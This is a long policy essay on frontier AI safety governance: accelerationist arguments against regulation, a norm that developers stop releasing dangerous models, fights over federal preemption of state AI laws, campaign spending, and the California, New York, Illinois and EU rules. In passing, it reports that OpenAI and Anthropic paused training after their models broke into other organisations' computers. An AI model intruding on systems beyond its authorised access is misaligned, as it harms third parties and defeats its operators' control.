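Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that opposes central control on more abstract grounds. Its best-known advocate writes as Beff Jezos, whose account Andreessen lists first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff begins by claiming that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). He argues that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways to do this, and that people should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

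His case against regulation relies on a result that the biologist R. A. Fisher proved about natural selection. In a simple version, suppose each kind of firm *i* has a fixed growth rate *fᵢ* and a share *pᵢ* of the economy, and the average growth rate is *f̄*. Firms that grow faster than average gain share:

d*pᵢ*/d*t* = *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

The average growth rate then rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates:

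d*f̄*/d*t* = Σ *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)² = Var(*f*)

If half the economy grows by 10% a year and the other half doesn't grow, average growth starts at 5% and initially rises by 0.25 percentage points a year, which is the variance (0.05²). If the two halves grow by 6% and 4%, the average also starts at 5% but initially rises 25 times more slowly. Beff argues that regulators reduce variety because they can only control what they understand, and that this slows the rise in average growth.

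The mathematics is sound but does not show whether the fastest-growing firms are good for people. Beff partly accepts this, saying that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life. But people can have good reasons to resist something even if nature tends towards it. One reader illustrated this in a reply to Beff's notes, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return nutrients to the ecosystem.

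Selection also works only if the other experiments can continue after one fails. If each of 100 experiments had an independent 1% chance of destroying the whole economy, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding more such experiments for the sake of variety would raise that risk. The duty to stop applies to experiments of this kind and leaves firms free to try almost anything else.

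### Rivals who will not wait

Andreessen thinks the greatest risk from AI is that China will dominate it and spread to other countries the methods it uses to control its own population. He wants the West to develop AI as fast as it can. Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories.

Wildeford draws a different conclusion from the same competition. He describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all companies are careful but each can gain an advantage by cutting corners. The usual remedy is a rule that binds every company. American law can supply one if the rivals are other American companies, so competition is a reason to enforce the norm rather than abandon it.

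American law cannot bind Chinese companies, which makes the problem harder. But China could still take part in safety agreements. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that President Biden and President Xi agreed to limit the use of AI in nuclear decisions. Such agreements may not extend to commercially valuable models. Without one that does, the argument about rivals is strongest where the danger is what China would do with the technology, and weaker where the danger is an American developer's own model, because winning the race would not make that model safer.

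Together, the four premises are good reasons to keep safety rules narrow, to be suspicious of rules that mainly burden small firms, and to want rivals bound by the same standards. But unless the risk of catastrophe is negligible, they do not support the conclusion that a developer should never hold a model back. Accelerationists assert that the risk is negligible but do not show it.

### Who rejects the norm

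Rejection probably damages the norm in different ways depending on whether it comes from a company bound by the norm, a government that could enforce it, or someone who is neither.

If a leading developer rejected the duty to stop, compliance would fall at once, because every leading developer is a critical adopter. Its rivals would also have to decide whether to condemn or copy it.

A government that rejects the norm weakens third-party reactions and implementation, but it breaks no promise, because the duty to stop does not bind it. Companies would expect fewer penalties for violating the norm, and one that held a model back could expect less support. Schmidt and Sikkink's work on torture suggests the expectation of punishment matters a good deal. A powerful government can also discourage others from enforcing the norm, as Vance tried to do when he said America "cannot and will not accept"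 foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

Outsiders such as Beff supply arguments that companies and officials may adopt later, but they cannot remove safeguards or repeal laws themselves. Investors have more direct influence because developers depend on their money.

The three kinds of speaker have also said different things. Andreessen and Beff openly contest the norm's validity by rejecting its core claim. Vance attacked "excessive" regulation and an "overly precautionary" regime, but he did not say that a company should release a model it could not make safe, and he promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse. He was mainly disputing whether governments should write safety into law, although he also ranked opportunity above safety. Sacks went further by calling Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering, which denies the danger that the duty is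 meant to prevent.

No developer with a published framework appears to have rejected the norm's core claim in its own name. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all loosened or reinterpreted commitments, but in the disputes that followed, none of them argued that a company may release a model whose dangers it cannot contain. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan came closest to an accelerationist premise, but he was objecting to stopping alone. A co-founder of the French company Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but is not on METR's list of published frameworks, warned that the costs of complying with Europe's AI Act could kill the company, but he was criticizing the law rather than the safety norm.

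These examples involve only a few of the companies that made commitments, so others may have rejected the norm outright. Companies also have little reason to reject the norm openly when they can rewrite their own frameworks. Still, the pattern suggests that executives continue to expect that they would face consequences for open rejection.

### From safety to opportunity

Governments changed their emphasis more visibly. Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI meetings at Bletchley Park in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. The Seoul summit of 2024 kept the focus on safety. France called the next one the AI Action Summit, and its themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access for all, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Vance told the delegates he was there to discuss AI opportunity,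 not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign a summit statement that discussed AI ethics.

Business groups and free-market think tanks approved of Vice President JD Vance's speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits focused on safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary regulation.

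Kraus traces the same shift through other institutions. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers that included testing for biological threats. A former White House adviser said the code was "built heavily upon" the promises companies had made to President Biden. In 2025 the G7 issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the new task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation.

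The Trump administration was an important cause, but not the only one. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding European rules for general-purpose models, although France had proposed regulating such models only eighteen months earlier. Kraus links the reversal partly to Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O was a former French minister and had belonged to Macron's party since it began. Fear of falling behind and growing evidence that AI was profitable also contributed.

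This is weaker evidence of rejection than it looks. A statement that omits safety does not deny that developers are responsible for it, and renaming an institute need not change its work. Several of the institutes continued to test jointly for AI threats, and governments continued to support the International AI Safety Report. Kraus nevertheless considers such efforts exceptions to the general trend.

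The Seoul commitments had set the Paris summit as the deadline for companies to publish safety frameworks. Wildeford, writing from Paris during the summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 and an update from Google DeepMind. More of the companies bound by the norm had therefore accepted it in writing, just as support fell among the governments that had helped to create it. A count of frameworks would not have captured that loss of support. The governments were paying less attention to whether companies kept their promises, and in March 2026 the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks itself.

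### The complaint that frameworks are too weak

Other critics think voluntary frameworks demand too little. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that "RSPs on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher). They argued that even a company founded for safety needs billions of dollars for training, and that its investors and computing providers will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

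In early 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and the geopolitical situation. It had made the promise in 2018 after protests by its employees.

The prediction has been fairly accurate for the most demanding commitments. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause before the promise had ever required a pause. xAI published its full framework six months after the Seoul deadline and exempted a model from its limit on dishonesty a week later. But the frameworks as a whole have not been "discarded". Companies still publish them, and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026, after its models had broken into another company.

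Hermle and Leicht's explanation is harder to confirm than their prediction. Karnofsky and Kaplan describe the pressure developers face from competitors and from what they would lose by slowing down, which fits the explanation, but neither account shows that investors demanded a weaker policy. The prediction is also limited to voluntary promises "on their own", and California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so developers' later conduct no longer tests purely voluntary promises.

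This critique can sound like Sacks's, since both sides doubt that a company's safety policy means what it appears to mean. But if an independent body could enforce the duty to stop, Hermle and Leicht's main objection would disappear, while Andreessen's would grow stronger. The critics of weak frameworks accept that developers should contain dangerous models, but object that a self-written promise is a poor way to make them do it. Counting their criticism as validity contestation would therefore make the norm look weaker than it is.

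The critique could still do harm if it persuaded people that frameworks were worthless. Companies would then gain less respect by publishing them and lose less by breaking them. Wildeford thinks voluntary commitments are worth supporting as a first step. They let companies find out which practices work before legislators require them, as airlines did before many aviation safety practices became law. They can also matter in court, because judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent.

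Gallagher wants neither AI companies nor legislators to write the detailed standards. She compares AI with accounting in the United States, where an independent board sets the rules for company accounts under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whom Sacks attacked, have proposed a similar arrangement, in which the government would choose the outcomes and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. The policy analyst Dean Ball also argues against having legislators set detailed standards now, because the technology is changing too fast for them to know which are best.

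## Industry support for preempting state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Parts of the technology industry want Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws. The president of OpenAI, which has promised to hold back dangerous models, is among the main donors to the best-funded campaign for preemption. Unlike someone who openly rejects the norm, a supporter of preemption may accept the duties but oppose the laws that enforce them.

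### Floors, ceilings and regulatory voids

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) traces the doctrine to the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication.

Preemption leaves states more power when the federal standard is a floor than when it is a ceiling. Under a floor, states cannot be laxer than the federal standard, but they can demand more, and their courts can still hold companies liable for harm (Buzbee, 2009). Under a ceiling, states cannot demand more than the federal standard. In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, the law professor William Buzbee (2007) preferred to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" because it rules out every other choice a state might make.

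Supporters of ceilings value that certainty because a company can plan around one known rule. Buzbee objects that a single institution may decide badly, because of poor information or industry influence, and then fail to correct its mistake. That risk is large for AI, since Congress rarely moves as quickly as Anthropic, which revised its own policy four times in the five months after version 3.0.

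In the third form, which Nash (2010) names in *Null Preemption*, the federal government chooses not to regulate and also stops the states from doing so. His main example is greenhouse gases from cars. The federal Environmental Protection Agency argued that it had no authority to limit them, and states could not do so without a federal waiver. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's argument in 2007, but the agency then refused to grant a waiver and set no limits for two more years.

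To see how the three forms differ, suppose the strictness of a safety law runs from 0 to 10, three states have laws at 8, 3 and 0, and Congress is considering a standard of 5.

| | State A | State B | State C | Strictest rule for a company operating in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Federal floor | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Federal ceiling | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bar on state law, no federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

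The last column matters most for frontier developers, because a company normally writes one safety framework and follows it everywhere. The ceiling raises the legal standard in two of the three states but lowers the standard the company follows. The same column also shows the best argument for preemption, which is that State A in effect regulates the whole country, although people elsewhere can't vote in its elections. Nash accepts that spillovers between states can justify even null preemption, but only when federal regulation would also cost more than it is worth. He thinks such cases are rare.

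### The moratorium of 2025

The first big attempt at AI preemption took the third form. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill. According to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, the House text directly prohibited states from enforcing AI regulations, with narrow exceptions that included generally applicable laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on 5 June, would instead have let states regulate AI but denied federal broadband subsidies to those that did.

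Neither version would have imposed a federal duty on developers in exchange. California's frontier safety law took effect in January 2026, so the House text would have stopped the state from enforcing it for most of its first decade.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget reconciliation bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* names Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, as the amendment's sponsors. It lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks of the left and right among the moratorium's opponents. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to strike it, and only Thomas Tillis voted to keep it (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium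 From Bill*). Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, and Blackburn of children, creators and conservatives, so the vote should not be read as support for the safety norm. Blackburn objected to the lack of a federal substitute, not to preemption itself. She said Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed preemptive legislation of its own on online privacy and children's safety.

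### From executive order to federal bills

In December 2025 President Trump revived the funding penalty that the Senate had rejected. His executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The technology industry welcomed the order. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected. By June 2026 Broadband Breakfast described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts.

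An order of this kind puts pressure on states without repealing their laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in May that the authority to preempt ultimately lies with Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). Nash argues that null preemption is harder to accept from the executive than from the legislature. The White House's March 2026 proposal also required no safety frameworks, but it was addressed to Congress.

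The proposals members of Congress wrote in 2026 included more federal rules. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that Blackburn's March draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would preempt state rules only where they conflict with it. The draft would probably leave states a good deal of room to regulate, because a stricter state rule does not necessarily conflict with a federal one if a company can obey both.

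On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states from regulating how companies build AI but still let them regulate how people use it. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have to publish safety frameworks and admit licensed auditors every six months. Both the federal duties and the limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

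The exchange was uneven because the freeze covered state laws on AI development in general, including a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, while the main safety duties fell on a handful of large companies. Nash counts a mismatch between what a government preempts and what it regulates as a kind of null preemption, and the draft seems to have contained such a mismatch.

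Opposition came quickly from several sides. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, said any attempt to restrict states was unacceptable, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

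### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. They introduced its safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, whose contents the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out. The bill would put a version of all four duties into federal law:

- Large developers would have to write, publish and obey a framework that meets federal minimum requirements.
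- They would have to report on the capabilities and risks of new models, and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.
- The very largest would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.
- The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

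The last power goes well beyond a company's promise to pause, because someone other than the developer would decide. A final order would expire after 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it with a new finding, and violating one could cost $10 million a day. The standard for safeguards is less strict, because it counts them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very profitable and very dangerous model might meet that standard, but an outside body would make the judgement with access to the company's unredacted records.

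In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the summary, the clause is "aimed at" the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is unclear how a ban on "new" obligations would affect laws already in force, although Trahan's office said the bill would federalise those three states' laws (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State attorneys general could still opt in to seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches of the reporting and audit duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement on the draft but said it needed "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

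State law could also be preempted before the federal requirements are ready. The new official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, and the summary gives no starting date for preemption. If preemption began on the day of enactment, then for about six months federal law would require companies to have a framework without setting a minimum for its contents. For delays of this kind, Nash suggests that Congress let state law stand until regulators have issued the federal rules.

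In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws weaker than its own requirements, which would let states set stricter rules, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

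### Who paid for what

The fight over preemption extended to election campaigns, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums to influence voters. The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First, a rival network heavily backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

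| Date | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Launches with about $100 million | Not yet founded |
| February 2026 | Plans to spend up to $125 million | Aims to raise $50 million; Anthropic pledges $20 million |
| June 2026 | Spends over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Spends about $15 million for him |
| End of September 2026 | Has received $125 million | Has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
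| November 2026 | Has just over $20 million left | No figure reported |

The February figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the September figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the rest from Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

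Bores co-wrote New York's frontier safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the law. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' spending at $21.3 million on this race, somewhat below the sum of Stan's figures, and $50.7 million on all the primaries. Both networks then became more cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

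OpenAI president Brockman donated his own money, and his donations are not company policy. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, a position consistent with either allowing or forbidding stricter state rules, but not with blocking state laws without federal rules to replace them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, though a gift for other purposes can free other donors' money for campaigns.

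Other large companies revealed less about their positions on preemption. Meta announced $65 million for state-level contests, split between a California committee and a national one. That money can influence who writes state laws, whether or not Congress preempts them. Alphabet and Microsoft donated to candidates of both parties through their ordinary corporate committees, which is weak evidence of either company's position. However, policy analysts said in May that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for a national standard that would replace state laws.

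Much of this spending did not fund arguments about AI. Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI. If an immigration advertisement helps defeat a legislator who wrote a safety law, it may discourage other legislators from enforcing the norm, but it is not contestation because it does not question the norm.

### What preemption contests

One can argue that supporting preemption is disguised validity contestation. Developers can and do loosen their own frameworks, and within the United States only state law holds them to those frameworks from outside. A person who believed that companies owe the public these precautions would want at least one binding version to survive. Anyone who tries to abolish the only binding version without offering another must therefore think that companies do not owe the public these precautions.

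The White House commitments of 2023 lend this argument some support. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all made them as a stopgap until regulation arrived, so a company that now wanted neither state nor federal law would be going back on that understanding.

But opposing state laws does not necessarily mean contesting the norm. The norm existed before any state wrote it into a statute, and on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account it binds developers mainly because they accept it. A person could sincerely think both that companies should stop when their safeguards are inadequate and that courts and legislators are bad at judging when safeguards are inadequate. The European Union also has rules for general-purpose models, so American preemption would not remove every legally binding version of the norm.

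Supporters of preemption usually reply that it concerns who should make the rule. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a "patchwork" of state laws could slow innovation and make American companies less competitive. Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, says the country should not fall behind China because of fifty different sets of rules. Both arguments are compatible with developers having duties. If fifty states disagreed about how to test a model for biological risks, a single standard might produce better testing at lower cost.

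Nash separates the question of whether regulation is desirable from the question of which government should decide. A dispute about who should make a rule assumes that someone will make one. Under null preemption, however, the federal government takes the decision away from the states and decides that there will be no rule. Complaints about a patchwork of state laws do not show that having no rule is best, so defenders of null preemption need a separate argument for that.

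### Three forms, three answers

The questions used earlier to classify a developer's statement also apply to a preemption proposal: whether it accepts the core claim, whether any exception has a clear limit, and whether the norm could still forbid anything.

A federal law that set only minimum requirements would easily pass this test. Congress would be endorsing the duties, states could still add to them, and developers in states without a safety law would have obligations for the first time. Such a law would also count as implementing the norm. Very weak requirements could still do harm if companies began to treat them as all that anyone could expect, but states would be free to correct that.

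How to classify support for a federal ceiling on state AI laws depends on what the federal law requires of developers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced accepts the norm's core claim and would let the government halt a model, so supporting it is at most applicatory contestation, over how strict the rule should be and who should write it. The act could also impose a stronger duty to stop than any company has promised. A ceiling that required only a published framework and banned states from asking for more would nominally pass the first question but nearly fail the third, since a company could comply without ever holding anything back.

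A bar on state laws without a federal substitute leaves no law that could forbid a release, although a company's own framework still might. The House's moratorium would have ended after ten years, but that is about three times as long as safety frameworks had existed by the end of 2026, and the bill did not promise a federal rule afterward. The moratorium would have removed the norm's legal force without addressing whether the norm was right, so its text alone is not enough to settle the classification. If a supporter also says that the feared catastrophes are imaginary, as Andreessen does, support for the moratorium is part of an open validity challenge. Supporters who say the dangers are real are harder to classify.

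### Professing a duty and opposing its enforcement

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction classifies what people say, so it can miss a company that endorses safety while funding a campaign against safety laws. Such a company resembles the states that joined the torture convention but rejected its committee. Their rejection weakened concordance without amounting to approval of torture. Covert exceptionalism, Stimmer's term for professing a norm while hiding conduct that breaks it, fits less well because lobbying is legal, donors' names are mostly public, and a company that opposes a law may still obey its own framework.

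The theories differ on how much harm this does. If norms depend mainly on acceptance, a developer that sincerely accepts the duty to stop but opposes enforcing it does the norm little harm. Schmidt and Sikkink's evidence on the expectation of punishment suggests the harm is greater. That evidence deserves more weight for the duty to stop, because it is the most expensive of the four duties and a company will be most tempted to drop it when a rival is close behind.

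Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its own promise to pause in the same month that it pledged $20 million to a group campaigning for stricter rules. The two decisions are consistent if the company believes that only a rule binding everyone can work, as its case for version 3.0 implies. Sacks would say that the company wants rules that burden its competitors. Under either explanation, Anthropic is supporting the norm as law while promising less voluntarily.

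Some choices reveal little about motives. Someone who sincerely wanted one national standard could oppose Trahan's planned floor because it would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. Supporting a politician is also ambiguous. Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his 2 June primary (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*), but he released his draft with compulsory audits two days later, so the support cannot count as an endorsement of the audits.

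Nash's remedy for regulatory delay would better test whether a company wants a single national rule or no rule at all. Suppose Congress offered to preempt state laws only when equally strict federal duties took effect. A company that wanted a single national rule would lose only some months of uniformity by accepting, while one that wanted no rule would have strong reason to insist that the state laws be preempted first.

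## Legal codification, reactions to breaches and the training pauses of 2026

The state laws that Congress may preempt are among the best evidence that the safety norm has gained ground. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most risk management by developers as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some of it into law. By the end of the year, three American states had passed laws requiring safety frameworks, and the European Union could fine the developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also interrupted some of their training after their models broke into other organisations' computers.

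### Three state laws

The California Legislature acted first. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of model weights. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

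Each company decides what its framework says. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model above a certain threshold until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work, while another writes that its leadership will review the test results and decide. Both have described how they review safeguards before a release, as SB 53 requires. If both then release a model above the threshold with untested safeguards, California's attorney general can sue the developer that promised outside testing, but probably has no case against the one that promised only a review.

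SB 53 therefore makes a pause commitment legally binding on companies that choose to write one, which gives them a reason not to. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect, though no public evidence links the two events. It is also unclear whether California could have enforced a promise in the RSP, because Anthropic has kept a separate compliance document since December 2025. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in a framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

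New York and Illinois copied most of California's approach. New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
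| Material revisions | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Duty to stop if safeguards are inadequate | No | No | No |

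Only Illinois requires audits. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave auditors access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a company could weaken its framework and still pass an audit a month later.

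The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The embarrassment of a court finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt a company more than the fine, if customers and governments care about the finding.

### How New York removed its duty to stop

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature originally passed it, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to others. The attorney general could seek a court order against the company and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation.

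Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

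Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The new text omits the ban on dangerous deployments and the reference to court orders, and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. It does forbid a developer to operate in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. On a literal reading of its start date, the original act was in force for about a week, though nobody appears to have enforced it.

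Hochul's objection has some force, because a company would have struggled to predict which risks a court would call unreasonable, although companies face the same uncertainty under ordinary negligence law. Complaining that a rule is vague is applicatory contestation. Legislators could have answered the complaint by defining unreasonable risk, but they deleted the rule instead.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and identifies four measures common to all of them: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. More demanding measures mostly disappeared. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and none of the newer state bills revived the requirement. Legislators added compulsory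 outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before it passed. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were those that resembled what companies already did. In their legislative findings, both California and New York called frameworks an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily, and complained that not all developers reported enough. Both states used a norm that leading companies had accepted as a reason to bind the rest, much as Finnemore and Sikkink's model would predict during a norm cascade.

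This is good evidence for the duty to publish and reasonably good evidence for the duty to disclose test results. The duty to match safeguards to thresholds became law in a weaker form, since a company must describe its safeguards and apply them but can choose how strong they are. Neither legislature made the duty to stop a legal requirement. Both only expressed it as a hope, writing in their findings that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care".

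### The European rules

European law comes closer to requiring developers to stop. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

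According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a signatory to the Code must state what level of systemic risk it considers acceptable, determine whether its model meets that standard, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. It must also put safeguards in place to ensure that the risk is acceptable. These commitments amount to something like a duty to stop if the model fails the standard, but the company sets that standard itself.

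The Code constrains that choice more than the American laws do. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories must also use outside evaluators, although CSIS notes exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for companies that cannot find qualified experts.

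Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also had powers that no American state gave its officials. It can obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion, nearly two thousand times the maximum for one violation in California. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the Commission can have models recalled. If the Commission used that power against a dangerous model, an outside body would be enforcing the duty to stop, whatever the company's own framework allowed.

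### Enforcement so far

No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to have become public by early December 2026. However, Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the European AI Office has begun to use its powers by sending its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Before August, the office could only hold what the European Commission called technical compliance dialogues.

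California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The state is still working out how to apply its law, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will have consequences elsewhere in the United States and abroad. California's first annual anonymised reports on safety incidents and on whistleblowers' complaints are due from January 2027. The main duties in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

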